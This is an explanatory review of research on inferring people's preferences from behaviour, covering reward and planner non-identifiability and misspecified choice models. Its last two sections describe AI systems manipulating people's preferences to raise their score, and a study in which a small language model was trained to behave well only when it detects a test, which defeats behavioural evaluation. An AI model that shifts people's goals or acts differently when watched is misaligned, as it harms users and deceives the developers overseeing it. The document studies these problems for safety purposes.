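Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an analyst cannot infer a person's biases and preferences together without assuming something about at least one of them. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy, p(R), and wants to infer R.

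Armstrong and Mindermann grant the observer complete knowledge of what the person would do in every situation. Even so, any reward function at all is consistent with the policy, because the planner might ignore the reward. They single out three extreme explanations of a policy π:

| Reward function | Planner | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Follows π whatever the reward | The person wants nothing |
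| 1 for each action in π, 0 for others | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | The person never makes a mistake |
| −1 for each action in π, 0 for others | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | The person always does the worst thing possible |

If a planner p with reward R produces the observed policy, so does an exactly backwards planner with reward −R. The 80/20 drivers could dislike each minute by 0.69 and favour the routes they dislike less, or enjoy each minute by 0.69 and favour the routes they enjoy less. Both explanations give the same formula for the route shares, so both predict that 89% of drivers will take the ring road after the roadworks. They differ only in whether the roadworks harmed the drivers. Observing a second network can rule out some potentials, but it can't distinguish these two explanations, because they predict the same route shares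 on every network.

One might dismiss the backwards drivers as a contrived hypothesis and look for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A program for any planner and reward becomes a program for the policy with one short addition, an instruction to run the planner on the reward. The shortest program for the policy is therefore barely longer than the shortest explanation of it.
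2. A program for the policy becomes a program for any of the three extreme explanations with a few more lines. These explanations are therefore among the simplest available.
3. Turning a sensible explanation into its mirror image takes little more than two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple.

The argument assumes a programming language in which these additions are short. Only someone who already knew the right explanation could design a language that encodes it as a single character.

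Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right explanation is much more complex than the extreme ones, because it must specify the size of every human bias. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would have to include such details. The case for this conjecture is mostly qualitative, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the right explanation were as short as the extreme ones, choosing the simplest explanation would produce a tie, and penalising slow programs doesn't break it.

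### Assumptions that rule explanations out

The observer therefore has to assume something about what people want, or how well they pursue it, that can't be learned from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. The description of Alice already includes the assumption that the undiscounted values of 7 and 4 are her real preferences and that the visit to the donut shop is a lapse. Someone who thinks Alice knows best when the donut is in front of her would say her plan was the mistake.

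It is easy to accept that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, and this assumption rules out the drivers who enjoy delay but avoid it. It doesn't rule out the person who never makes a mistake, and assuming that people are nearly optimal even favours that explanation. The reward function in that explanation resembles the road costs built from log probabilities, which fitted every choice but failed to predict the effect of the diversion. Requiring rewards to depend on a few features, such as minutes and turns, usually excludes such a reward function.

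Alice's apparent taste for donuts passes both tests because it is simple and makes her choices nearly optimal. Plausible but wrong explanations like this one are therefore the greater danger in practice.

People constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share normative assumptions. An analyst might try to use those judgments, but they differ between cultures, and even one person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

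Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls a bet from an opponent. She may want the money. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, want him to win, and believe from his confident manner that he has the better cards. If she were a computer program, reading the code could show which motive she had, because one version would estimate her chances from the cards and the other from her opponent's behaviour. Even then, the reader would have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance. Finding the equivalent variables in a human brain is much harder.

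Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In the first version, the analyst knows the person's rewards in some tasks and uses those tasks to train a neural network to imitate the person's planning. The analyst then searches for the rewards that would make this network reproduce the person's behaviour in the other tasks. In the second version, the analyst knows no rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal, and learns the planner and the rewards together.

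Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people moving around a grid. Some of these people discounted hyperbolically, some looked only a few steps ahead, and others overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed. Learning the planner sometimes inferred rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this worsened the inferred rewards far more than learning the bias improved them, even when the analyst knew some of the rewards. These results used the planning networks of 2019. Shah and colleagues expected better networks to improve the method, but it would still need the assumptions.

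### How far a wrong choice model distorts rewards

Every model of choice is wrong to some degree, so an analyst needs to know how much error is tolerable. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a choice model as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Let f be the analyst's model, g the way people really choose and R* their true reward. With unlimited data, the analyst finds a reward R̂ for which

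f(R̂) = g(R*).

The model f is robust to g if R̂ is always an acceptable substitute for R*. Skalse and Abate consider two standards for an acceptable substitute: the weaker requires both rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Analyst's model | Errors it tolerates if only the optimal policies matter | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking matters |
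|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Action-based model | Any, as long as the best action is always the likeliest and every action has some chance | A wrong noise scale |
| Causal entropy model | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong noise scale |

The action-based model tolerates almost any pattern of errors, provided that in every situation people choose the best action more often than any other. Alice fails this condition at the door of the donut shop, as does anyone whose bias leads them to make the wrong choice most often.

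These standards don't distinguish a small error from a large one. In 2022, Skalse and Abate supposed that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to a slightly wrong reward. They tested this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), which required a measure of the distance between reward functions. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work, because rewards of −0.001 and 0.001 per minute are numerically close but rank every pair of routes in opposite orders. The paper's measure first removes anything that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as a potential, then scales both rewards to the same length and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

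The main theorem applies to any model that recovers the correct ranking when the model is true, including the action-based and causal models. Such a model keeps the error below a threshold ε exactly when, for every reward R, people with reward R behave as the model predicts for some reward within ε of R. A wrong model is therefore safe only if its mistakes about behaviour are equivalent to small changes in the reward.

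That is a demanding condition, and two further results show how easily it fails. First, in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small difference between people's policies and the model's predictions can produce an error of at least 1. The reason is that people may be nearly indifferent. If the routes take 10 and 12 minutes, 50.05% of drivers take the faster one when each minute has a cost of 0.001, and 49.95% do when each minute has a benefit of 0.001. A discrepancy of a tenth of a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The same discrepancy hardly matters for the 80/20 drivers, for whom even a full percentage point changes the inferred cost only from 0.69 to 0.73 per minute.

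Second, a wrong discount factor can produce an error of at least 0.5, however close it is to the true one. Suppose people discount by 0.99 per step and the analyst assumes 0.98. At the true rate, giving the bridge a potential of 1,000 adds 990 to the reward for arriving there and subtracts 1,000 for leaving, which has no effect on behaviour. At the analyst's rate, the addition would have to be 980 to have no effect, so the analyst mistakes the extra 10 for a real preference for the bridge. This discrepancy grows without limit as the potential increases. Slightly wrong transition probabilities have a similar effect, but a wrong noise scale does not change the ranking of policies.

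Skalse and Abate conclude that analysts should be cautious about using inverse reinforcement learning to find out what people want. However, their results concern guarantees over all possible reward functions, and a reward with a potential of 1,000 on one bridge is unlikely to describe anyone's preferences. They acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could remove the worst cases, provided that the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

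Villin and colleagues reach a milder conclusion, though they restrict the reward to a weighted sum of known features. If the person departs from the assumed choice model, for instance because the analyst has the wrong noise scale, the method's guarantee weakens only in proportion to how far the person falls short of optimal. That is reassuring if the person makes small errors, but not if bias leads them to choices far worse than optimal.

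### People who are still learning

Most choice models assume that people have settled preferences and know what they are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers a film service whose user is still finding out which films they like. The user tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best, so an analyst who assumes the early choices reflect settled preferences will misjudge what the user likes.

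Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse two kinds of learner mathematically. The first has vanishing regret, meaning that its average loss from not having picked the best option all along shrinks towards zero. For this learner, the analyst can simply predict that the last choice was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these predictions is at most 1 more than the learner's regret. But they prove that no method can reliably recover the rewards. Once a user watches only thrillers, for example, the analyst can't tell from the record whether comedies are a close second or a distant last.

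The second learner chooses noisily according to its current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true values. The analyst can recover the rewards by treating each option's share of past choices as its logit probability. If a user has watched thrillers 60% of the time and comedies 30%, the inferred difference in reward is ln 2, or 0.69, at a noise scale of 1. Early exploration distorts the shares, but the distortion fades as the record grows. The proof assumes that the analyst knows the noise scale and the sum of the rewards.

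Perfect choices reveal less about a learner's preferences than noisy ones, as is also true for people whose preferences are settled. A recommender system can find the first learner's favourite genre, but it can't work out what to suggest when that genre is unavailable.

### When the record leaves something out

A choice may also look like a mistake because the analyst doesn't know what the chooser saw. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. Every decision is correct, but the records omit blood pressure. A standard model infers that B is better for everyone, by ln 3 (about 1.10) units of reward, and that doctors choose the wrong treatment a quarter of the time. A system that planned with this reward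 would give the wrong treatment to every patient with low blood pressure.

Benac and colleagues ask how much missing information it would take to make the recorded decisions look optimal. They first use the causal model to fit one reward function to all the patients. They then fix that function and adjust the reward separately for each patient's record, keeping the total size of the adjustments as small as possible while matching the doctors' actions to a chosen standard. Because the shared reward is already fixed, the adjustments account only for behaviour that the recorded data can't explain.

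They tested the method on simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator and records from intensive care. The adjustments grew in proportion to the amount of information hidden, and hiding unimportant features had little effect. The adjustments also separated cases according to the hidden circumstances behind the decisions. The adjustments don't show what information was missing, but large ones are a sign that an analyst should collect better data before relying on the inferred reward.

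The method assumes that the doctors are experts. If they are not, their errors will look like missing information. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between these two explanations depends on whether one trusts the doctors or the records more, so the assumption of expertise is also normative.

### Learning from several imperfect people

With a limit of 3 units on Alice's average loss, the feasible-set method of Kim and colleagues would allow the true answer, that the cafe is worth 3 more than the donut. It would also allow the donut to be worth more than the cafe, so we couldn't tell from her lunches alone which she values more.

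Observing several people with different weaknesses can give better results. Kim and colleagues prove that the inferred rewards are nearly right if some weighted mixture of the observed people behaves almost optimally and the limits on their losses are small. No single person has to be good at everything, so one might drive well on motorways and another on city streets. Adding a new person is guaranteed to narrow the possible rewards if they spend enough time in situations nobody else has covered and the limit on their loss is strict enough.

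Maximum entropy can keep a fixed error on such data because likelihood methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes. The feasible-set method did better than the alternatives Kim and colleagues tried, both in a grid world and in fine-tuning a language model. They chose the language-model test because the people who rate models' answers also differ in skill. In practice, the difficulty is setting the limits, because an analyst has to judge how far people fall short of what they want without knowing what that is.

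### AI systems that act on inferred preferences

Many of these researchers want AI systems to learn what people value by watching them. A wrong inference does more harm than a bad forecast, because the system acts on it. Suppose a navigation app infers from Alice's lunches that she likes donuts and starts routing her past more donut shops. She buys more donuts, which is a success according to the app's model, but each one leaves her 3 units worse off than a meal at the cafe.

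Armstrong and Mindermann define this kind of harm in terms of regret. A system overrides a person's preferences when it puts them in situations where their own behaviour serves those preferences badly. Manipulative advertising is a mild case. A system that is uncertain about what people want may gain by changing what they want. If it assigns a small probability to a reward that is very easy to satisfy, its expected score may be higher when it pushes people to pursue that reward than when it helps them with their present goals.

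Inferring the right reward would not fully solve the problem. A system that knew Alice preferred the cafe could serve that preference best by making her lunch decisions for her. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework cannot yet represent the value of deciding for oneself.

Skalse and Abate recommend that developers examine learned rewards carefully before using them, combine behaviour with other sources of data, and use planning methods that allow for errors in the reward.

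### Inferring a language model's objectives from its outputs

Developers face a similar inference problem when they try to judge from a language model's test answers whether it has the objectives they intended. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what developers can learn from such tests if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

A test can verify a hypothesis about a model's objectives only if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities for the possible test results. Santos-Grueiro calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal that correlates with being tested, even an imperfect one such as the style of the prompts.

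If the signal that suggests a test is present throughout the evaluation, a model that always complies and one that complies only when it detects that signal will produce the same results, so the developers can't tell from a perfect score which one they have. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to behave in both ways and that the evaluators see only its outputs. The conditional behaviour need not be strategic. A model that overfitted to the style of test prompts would get the same score as one that behaved well in order to pass.

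To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary supervised training to make Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, follow a conditional policy. The model complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when the prompt conveyed the same intent only implicitly. Because Santos-Grueiro trained the model to behave this way, the experiment is not evidence of how often models develop such behaviour on their own.

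Santos-Grueiro's evaluator faces a different obstacle from Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who knows the whole policy and still can't separate the planner from the reward. The evaluator sees only the part of the policy that the tests cover. Tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use would remove the effect of evaluation awareness, but they would still sample only some of the situations the model might meet. Santos-Grueiro argues that verification needs information beyond inputs and outputs, such as signals from inside the model. Developers can inspect a model's internal computations far more easily than an economist can inspect a driver's brain. But as with the poker player, they have to establish what the internal variables represent before they can read an objective from them.
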